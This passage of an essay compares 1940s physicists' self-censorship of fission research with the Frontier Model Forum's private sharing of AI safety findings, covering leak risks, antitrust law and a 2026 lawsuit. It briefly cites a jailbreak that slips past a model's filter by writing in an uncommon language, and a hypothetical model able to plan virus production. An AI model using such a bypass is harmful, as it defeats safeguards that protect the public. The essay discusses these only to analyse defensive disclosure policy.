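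While Pegram deliberated, Szilard and his friends recruited other laboratories. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist, cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, which would establish who had made each discovery first. The journals would delay printing until they were certain it would do no harm. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

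Two prominent British physicists promised their support. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to cooperate. John Tate, editor of the *Physical Review*, could put anyone else who submitted a relevant paper in touch with the organisers. The main group that had not yet agreed was the French.

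### Why Paris published

Joliot-Curie believed in the open exchange of science, but he and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski also had practical reasons to refuse. Weart describes several:

- They thought a bomb would need tons of natural uranium and was many years away, while industrial nuclear power seemed much closer.
- They needed money to develop that power, and would find it harder to raise if someone else published first.
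- They doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact. As far as they knew, two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were behind it.
- They did not believe that manuscripts could circulate in four countries without reaching Germany or the Soviet Union.

A press error made the French more suspicious. In February the news agency Science Service had reported that the Carnegie group had seen neutrons from uranium. These neutrons came out seconds after fission and were too few to sustain a chain reaction. But in March the agency described the Paris result as a confirmation of the Carnegie one, so the French probably thought the Americans were already publishing and taking the credit.

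The French cabled that the plan was "very reasonable but comes too late", and cited the February report. Szilard replied that the Carnegie result was harmless and that the group had since promised to cooperate. Joliot-Curie finally answered, "my opinion is to publish now". In a letter on 19 April, he wrote that he accepted the principle of an agreement, but that it would work only if it covered every laboratory likely to study the question. Szilard could not have met that condition, since he wanted to keep the results from laboratories in Germany.

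Pegram also decided in favour of publication. Szilard later blamed the decision on a misunderstanding. He had told Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, about Columbia's results, and Goldhaber had promised to keep them secret. Rabi discovered that Goldhaber knew and concluded that the results had already leaked.

On 22 April the Paris group published a paper estimating that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it is. Physicists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments. Weart concludes that the French results set off official research programmes in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

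### Graphite, plutonium and a paper that got through

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. The United States was still neutral, and its journals kept publishing fission research almost as before. The government had set up a committee on uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, but it left secrecy to the physicists. In April 1940 an admiral at one of the committee's meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

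Szilard had already begun withholding his own work. In February he sent the *Physical Review* a paper arguing that a reactor built from uranium and graphite would probably work, and asked the journal to hold it. He also used the paper to put pressure on the government. He had Albert Einstein write a letter warning that the paper would appear unless someone acted to withhold it, and an adviser passed the letter on to President Roosevelt. In May Szilard told Tate that Briggs had asked for a further delay.

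A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more easily. A good moderator absorbs very few neutrons. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon, which can be used in the form of graphite, absorbs extremely few. When Szilard suggested keeping the measurement secret, Fermi lost his temper. But Pegram, who had chosen publication a year earlier, asked Fermi to withhold it, and Fermi did.

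In late May, Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper about the common form of uranium, which does not easily split. Turner predicted that a reactor would turn some of it into a new element that splits easily. This element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, which implied that there was an official policy. Turner agreed to delay publication.

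On 15 June the *Physical Review* published a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson in Berkeley, who had made the element neptunium by bombarding uranium with neutrons. Making neptunium was the first step on Turner's route to plutonium, but McMillan and Abelson had not seen the connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested against the publication. Authors could hardly withhold a result they did not recognise as dangerous, so somebody else had to look at their papers as well.

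### The Breit committee

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had recently joined a division of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences. He proposed that the council review papers before publication. Weart dates the proposal to around the beginning of June 1940, but *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), Henry Smyth's official account of the American bomb project, dates it to April. The council set up a committee covering all fields of possible military interest, and Breit chaired its uranium group.

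When an editor doubted whether to print a paper on fission, he sent it to Breit, who usually circulated it among the group's members and told the editor what they had decided. The journals printed papers that the group considered harmless and held back the rest, which only a limited number of researchers could see. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

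Smyth calls this arrangement "purely voluntary", and no law required editors to send in papers or to follow the group's advice. Weart slightly overstates the case in writing that physicists ran it without any government participation, since Smyth lists Briggs, a government official, among the members.

The secrecy worked well. The papers that the *Physical Review* withheld included two on the discovery of plutonium, which Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues had submitted in January and March 1941. *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (APS News, 2024) recounts that they appeared in April 1946. Seaborg and McMillan still received credit despite the five-year delay, sharing a Nobel Prize for the work in 1951.

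The arrangement had no clear procedure for ending the secrecy. In March 1946 Tate wanted to print 18 withheld papers and letters. He consulted Richard Tolman, who had led the bomb project's committee on declassification. Tolman replied that a paper belonged to its author, and that neither the author nor the editor had a legal duty to ask anyone before publishing. He still advised Tate to ask, in case a paper broke the Espionage Act. Szilard told Tate that an author should not have to judge what was safe for national defence, and Tate referred him to the army officer in charge of declassification.

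### Why the second attempt did better

The war changed people's minds. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, wrote to Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". The war also reduced the number of people who had to agree. Szilard had needed the cooperation of laboratories in four countries, but scientists in Britain, France and Germany were already silent by the time Breit sought the cooperation of American editors.

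Dated submissions protected the authors' credit, but they can't explain the difference by themselves, because Weisskopf had already offered them in 1939. They became more attractive once physicists who delayed publication no longer expected to see the same result published from Paris. Szilard had also wanted to pay young physicists for withholding their results, but Briggs's committee did not adopt the idea.

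The biggest improvement was probably having a recognised body make the decisions. In 1939 Fermi, Pegram and Joliot-Curie each had to be persuaded, and any of them could defeat the plan by refusing. Breit approached editors from within a respected institution, and his group could catch a paper whose authors had missed its importance.

But the group was tested only briefly. Smyth records that most American physicists were soon absorbed in war work and the number of papers sent for review fell almost to zero.

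### Did the graphite secret mislead Germany?

German physicists ran their own tests on graphite later in 1940 and concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, a much rarer moderator, and never obtained enough. Weart suggested that Fermi's figure could have led them to a different approach and might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024) draws on German and American wartime reports to challenge the usual account, in which the physicist Walther Bothe made a mistake that Fermi's figure would have exposed. Bothe's graphite really was unsuitable, because it contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly, than any that Fermi considered. According to EPJ's summary of the study, American manufacturers could use exceptionally pure petroleum coke, while German graphite came from coal. Both sides also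 used incorrect figures for carbon. The study concludes that Germany made a rational choice, given its materials and wartime priorities.

This weakens Weart's suggestion without refuting it. Fermi's result would have given German physicists a reason to look for purer graphite, but they would still have had to produce it in wartime. Even a working reactor might not have led to a bomb. According to *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* in Physics Today, the historian Mark Walker argues that Germany had no equivalent of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, because its officials and scientists did not expect nuclear weapons to be ready in time for use in the war. Other researchers dispute his account. At most, secrecy about graphite may have delayed a German reactor, and nobody has shown that it prevented a German bomb.

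### What Georgy Flerov noticed

The secrecy also drew attention to the research. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the armed forces, searched foreign journals for work on fission. He found that American, British and German scientists had published nothing on it for two years, according to the Linda Hall Library, and concluded that they must be working on a bomb. He wrote to Igor Kurchatov, his former superior, and then to Stalin, urging the Soviet Union to resume its own research.

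Flerov was right about the Americans, but the physicists' silence was weaker evidence than it looks in hindsight, because many of them had moved to other war work. The secrecy was also public knowledge. TIME reported during the war that the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council had announced "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one.

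The Linda Hall Library credits Flerov's letter to Stalin with promptly starting the Soviet bomb programme, but Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* notes that nobody knows whether Stalin saw it. The army released Flerov for nuclear research in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. Soviet physicists had learned the science largely from others' papers, before journals stopped publishing fission research. In February 1941 Maslov, in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, cited research papers, most of them from abroad, as evidence that a chain reaction was possible. Flerov took the later absence of such papers as a sign that someone was using the research.

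### The state takes over

The American government took control gradually, mainly by funding the research. In June 1940 Roosevelt placed Briggs's committee under the new National Defense Research Committee, which gave Columbia a $40,000 contract that November. A year later it had approved sixteen projects worth about $300,000, and in December 1941 the government decided to expand the work. The National Research Council's voluntary system still formally existed in June 1945, but by then most of the physicists it covered had long been doing war work.

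The press remained under a voluntary system throughout the war. From 1943 the Office of Censorship included atomic energy among the subjects it screened for, but it "lacked legal teeth", as the historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *A tale of openness and secrecy*, published in Physics Today. In early 1946 a book on fission ran into trouble after it was submitted to a publisher, although its authors insisted that any physicist could have worked out its contents from Smyth's account and the open literature. Later that year Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which created a legal category of secret nuclear information called "restricted data". The government relied on this law in its 1979 case against *The Progressive*.

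## The Frontier Model Forum, and agreement among rivals on what to withhold

Gregory Breit's committee of physicists could advise American journals to hold back a paper on fission, whichever laboratory had submitted it. AI developers have no comparable committee. The closest is the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that drew up reporting tiers for biological tests. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information privately about dangers in their models. The Forum has described the agreement several times but has not published the text.

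### What the members signed

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. All six signed the agreement, after their experts and lawyers had spent about a year working out what they could share. It covers three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards;
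- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who might be behind them and how they work;
- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

K's ability to plan the production of a virus would be a capability of concern. If users could get past its filter by writing in an uncommon language, that would be a vulnerability.

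Members choose what to share, and only other members receive it, for use only in safety and security work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted purposes, including better safeguards, model evaluations and safety research. If K's developer shared its elicitation method, a rival could use it to test its own model for dangerous biology, but not to build a better product for drug companies. This limit would be hard to enforce. xAI could not show that OpenAI had used its secrets, even though it claimed that someone had copied files. Misuse could be harder to show here, because the rival would have the method lawfully.

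In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* said members had shared information of the kinds covered by their agreement, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biological and hacking questions that have both harmless and harmful uses. In May it added that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it did not describe any of them.

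The Forum's examples all concern weaknesses and defences. It has not described a case in which one company warned the others that a model had acquired a dangerous ability. Companies may have given such warnings, since the February statement refers to all three categories, but there is much less public evidence of them than of the exchange of jailbreaks.

The Forum also hasn't disclosed how many warnings members have sent, which companies sent them or how quickly. The legal researcher Felstead (2025) remarked in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* on how few details were public, and the Forum's later accounts filled only some of the gaps. None of those accounts mentions a penalty for a member that leaks a warning, misuses it or never contributes one. Outsiders can't tell whether the agreement itself contains such penalties.

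### Warning rivals, withholding from the public and slowing down

When K's developer discovers the uncommon-language trick, it can tell the other five members so that they can check their own filters. The six companies could also promise one another not to publish anything about the trick, which would keep the information from everyone else. Or they could promise not to release any model stronger than K until they have all fixed their filters, which would keep a product from customers.

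Companies can do one of these without the others. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the findings, so they cooperated without keeping the results secret. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in 2023 that combined all three. As Felstead describes it, a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous abilities would stop working on that model and tell the other developers. All of them would then pause work on similar models and stop publishing related research until they had adequate safeguards.

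There is good evidence that the Forum's members warn one another, although it comes from the Forum itself.

There is less evidence that the companies withhold findings jointly. The Forum calls the exchange confidential, so a company that receives a warning is presumably not allowed to publish it. The Forum also plans to distribute tools that it considers "too sensitive to release publicly", and it has recommended which parts of a biological evaluation to keep private. But there is no public evidence that any member has promised the others to withhold its own findings, so each company apparently still decides for itself whether to publish them.

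Nothing in the Forum's accounts suggests an agreement to slow down. The evidence on that comes from public statements of what the companies want. In September 2026, the heads of several leading developers supported a slower pace, and by December Anthropic and OpenAI had both called for structured constraints on the most advanced models (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Recommend Structured Constraints On Frontier AI Models*). It is now for a court to decide whether these statements also amount to an agreement.

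### Cooperation against copying

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum for a more commercial purpose. They wanted to detect Chinese competitors that were training models on the answers of American ones, a technique called distillation. Companies often distill their own models to make cheaper versions, as Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* explains. The three developers object to outsiders who do it covertly and in breach of their terms of service.

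The companies stand to gain a lot of money from stopping unauthorised copying. American officials have estimated that it costs the country's AI companies billions of dollars a year in lost profits, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026). The companies also have a security argument, since a copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) reported that the American companies worry that imitations threaten national security.

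Rivals may withhold hazardous findings even when they would all gain from sharing them. Suppose six companies each have one finding. Sharing it costs a company $5 million, because it exposes a weakness or gives away part of a technical lead, and saves each of the other five $3 million. If all six share, each receives $15 million in benefits and comes out $10 million ahead. But a company that takes the others' findings and keeps its own comes out $15 million ahead. If every company withholds its finding for this reason, none of them gains anything.

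Members that expect to deal with one another for years may still share information, since the others may stop sharing with a company that never contributes. But a voluntary agreement gives them no other obvious way to respond to such a company.

Information about copying is easier to share. A list of suspicious accounts reveals little about how K works, so K's developer loses almost nothing by sending it. The developer also benefits directly if rivals block those accounts, because the copier then has less material for building a cheap competitor to K. The copier is outside the group and is an opponent of all three companies.

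The public record fits this reasoning but doesn't prove it. Members were exchanging jailbreaks before their cooperation on copying became public, so they share some safety information without such an obvious commercial reward. Outsiders can't compare how much members share of each kind, because the Forum publishes no counts. The companies seem more willing to talk publicly about copying. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from FDD, a Washington think tank that focuses on national security, says they planned to report publicly on the Chinese attempts they detected. The Forum has made no similar promise about capabilities of concern.

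### How long six companies can keep a secret

A secret that several companies know lasts only as long as all of them keep it. Suppose K's developer tells the other five members how it drew out the virus plan, and each of the six has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the method secret for a year. If those chances are independent, the probability that all six keep it is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. Over two years, the probability falls to 28 per cent. For the secret to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting one year, each company would need a 98.3 per cent chance of keeping it.

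The companies' chances of leaking may not be independent, because several may use the same contractor or suffer the same attack. If all six companies always leaked together, the probability of keeping the secret for a year would be 0.9. If no two ever leaked in the same year, it would be 0.4. So 0.53 is a rough guide, but the secret is almost certainly less safe with six companies than with one.

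It is also harder to tell who leaked a secret when six companies hold it. A company that expects the others to share the blame has less reason to spend money protecting someone else's secret.

This arithmetic leaves out a benefit of sharing, which is that a warning may prevent a careless publication. The other five companies employ similar researchers and may well find the method themselves. A company that finds it without a warning may not realise how dangerous it is and may publish it, as the Berkeley physicists did with neptunium in 1940. If the rivals are likely to find the method within a few months anyway, K's developer gives up little secrecy by telling them.

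K's developer can also share less, telling the others only that K is unexpectedly good at one stage of virus production. They can then test their own models at that stage, while the prompts and the plan stay inside one company. The name of the stage is still hazardous, so the recipients should share it with only a few testers. The Forum has not said whether its members must do this.

### Developers outside the Forum

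Frédéric Joliot-Curie told Leo Szilard in 1939 that an agreement on secrecy would work only if it covered every laboratory likely to study the question. The Forum's agreement does not meet that condition, because Elon Musk's AI company, France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek were not on the member list the Forum published in May 2026. If there were a 30 per cent chance that one of these companies would find K's method and publish it within a year, the probability of the secret lasting would fall from 0.53 to 0.37.

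In February the Forum said it intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other leading AI companies, and it was still working on this in May. Chinese developers are unlikely to be early candidates, since three of the Forum's members are using it to defend themselves against Chinese competitors. The members may have good reason not to trust those companies with a jailbreak. But a Chinese developer that doesn't know its next model can plan a virus may release it without a filter, which would endanger Americans too.

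Developers that publish model weights benefit most from a warning before release, when they can still decide to keep the weights private or remove dangerous material from the training data. After release, they can't correct the copies people have already downloaded. A developer that runs its model only on its own computers can still use a warning after release, because correcting the filter once protects every conversation from then on.

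This problem also exists inside the Forum, because Meta, a member, has released the weights of several of its Llama models. Once a model's weights are public, no agreement among the members can keep its abilities secret. The only useful cooperation is therefore to warn the developer before release, which may mean revealing a hazardous finding to a company that has not yet decided how widely to release its own model.

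### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal "per se", meaning without asking whether they did any good. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. The government can sue, and so can customers and competitors, who can generally recover three times their losses if they win.

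Felstead's analysis gives a rough idea of where cooperation on AI safety would fall.

| What developers do | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| One developer pauses or withholds on its own | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Rivals exchange warnings about jailbreaks or attackers | Rule of reason, with a good safety justification |
| Rivals agree to pause when one of their models fails a test | High risk, since a court could treat it as a per se illegal limit on output |
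| Rivals each promise a shared auditor that they will pause when it reports a failed test | Still risky, but with a better argument for the rule of reason |
| Rivals pause because a law requires it | Lawful |

The risk also depends on what companies talk about. a16z (2026), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, told regulators that exchanges about future prices, output and innovation plans "should remain highly suspect". A warning about K could easily include such plans, for example if its developer told rivals that K had crossed a biological threshold and would come out in June with a new filter. The developer should leave the release date out of the warning.

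A joint decision to withhold a finding is harder to classify, and the Supreme Court has ruled against similar arrangements. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), it ruled against a group of dentists who had agreed not to send patients' X-rays to insurers, who wanted them to check whether treatment was necessary. The dentists argued that insurers might misread the X-rays and refuse to pay for needed care. The court would not let competitors decide together that their customers were better off without information they wanted. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), it had also rejected the society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

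For K, these cases suggest that the antitrust risk depends on which layer the companies withhold. No legitimate customer needs the virus plan, so an agreement not to publish it would hardly affect competition. An agreement to hide how often K's filter fails would be much riskier, since customers could use those figures to choose between K and a rival. Smaller developers might also complain if the leading companies jointly stopped publishing safety research that others had relied on. Antitrust law would therefore put some pressure on companies to separate hazardous findings from embarrassing ones, though it was not designed for that purpose.

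Cooperating to prevent copying carries its own legal risk, because an agreement among competitors to cut off another competitor can be an illegal boycott. The companies are safer if they share evidence but each decides for itself which accounts to close.

### The subscribers' lawsuit and the request for a waiver

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay that urged AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued the companies in federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported their argument that the companies had made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions.

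The plaintiffs object to what they call an attempt to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they trace the coordination to July, when senior employees of several developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". That statement asked governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, which is the kind of request the plaintiffs say they accept.

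No ruling in the case had been reported by early December. The plaintiffs will probably have the most trouble proving an agreement. Competitors may lawfully watch one another and act alike, and four executives can praise the same idea in public without having promised one another anything. The plaintiffs' case would be much stronger if internal messages showed that the companies had agreed on dates or limits. The plaintiffs would also have to show that a slowdown had harmed subscribers.

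The lawsuit concerns an alleged agreement to slow down, so a ruling against the companies would not by itself make the Forum's warnings illegal. But it could make the companies' lawyers more cautious about any conversation with a rival.

Amodei had anticipated this problem in the September essay, writing that the government did not need to take part in talks between developers but should "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety rules but replied that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption" or new legislation to begin the work.

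Both may be right, because the answer depends on what the companies want to discuss. The Forum's members have exchanged jailbreaks since 2025 without an exemption specific to AI, and say that their arrangements comply with antitrust law. An agreement on how fast to develop models would be far riskier legally. A waiver from the antitrust agencies might not have been enough to protect it, because private plaintiffs could still have sued. To prevent those lawsuits, the companies would need an exemption from Congress.

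Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, describes several ways Congress could change the law. A law on joint research already subjects qualifying projects to the rule of reason and can limit damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could add a narrow, temporary exception for pauses in response to a specific danger. It could also copy the antitrust exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which covers companies that exchange information about cyber threats. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the 2015 wording already covers some AI safety research, but thinks an explicit exemption would be safer.

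Regulators could help without new legislation. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000, and did not replace them. In 2026 they asked the public what new guidance should contain. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for guidance on AI safety and security. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) recommended clear protection for low-risk exchanges, such as sharing old or anonymised data, and continued scrutiny of riskier ones. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance.

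ICLE, a research centre on law and economics, proposed protecting collaborations whose members together hold no more than 20 per cent of a market, or 25 per cent for research. That would do little to protect the Forum, whose members include most of the leading American developers. But ICLE also wanted protection for sharing intelligence about cyber threats, and favourable treatment for joint safety standards that are open to everyone on equal terms.

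Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution and guidance the quicker one. For warnings, which are probably lawful already, guidance may be enough. A promise to withhold or slow down needs more supervision, because the companies could use an exemption to protect their profits.

### Who gets the warning

The case for private sharing is strongest when several models have the same weakness. If the uncommon-language trick works on K and four other models, publishing it would help attackers before any of the models were fixed, but if K's developer kept quiet, the other four would stay exposed. A private warning lets the developers repair the filters on all five models first and publish afterwards. Even before the 2025 agreement, the Forum had arranged for researchers at other companies to be told about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing.

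The public can't tell whether members publish their findings after warning each other privately, or share them through the Forum instead of publishing. The Forum describes no deadline by which members must publish what they have shared. Anthropic sets such deadlines for software flaws, though it has not always clearly kept to them.

Officials may not hear of a shared finding either. The Forum plays no part in mandatory incident reporting, according to slides it presented in May at NIST's workshop *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It also advises governments against rules under which sharing a finding with rivals could trigger a duty to report it. It reasons, sensibly, that companies that fear a penalty will share less. But if governments followed this advice without creating another channel, six competitors could know about a danger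 that no regulator had heard of. The Forum says it is exploring ways to share information with governments.

Smaller developers don't receive the warnings, and their customers may conclude that the large companies' models are safer when those companies just have better information. The same complaint came up in a dispute over the White House's rules for reviewing advanced models. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the rules were unpublished, the companies that had read them were mostly large, and open-source developers had largely been left out.

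Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning another private body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. They had first wanted federal supervision, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the new body would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers were still undefined in September.

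Certified auditors could be useful if they were allowed to read the Forum's warnings and confirm that members were withholding them for safety reasons. In the meantime, the Forum could take the simpler step of publishing its agreement, with sensitive details removed, and reporting each year how many warnings members had sent in each category and how many it had later made public. A small developer could then see how many warnings it was missing and ask to receive them on the same terms as Google, while an attacker would learn almost nothing from the numbers.
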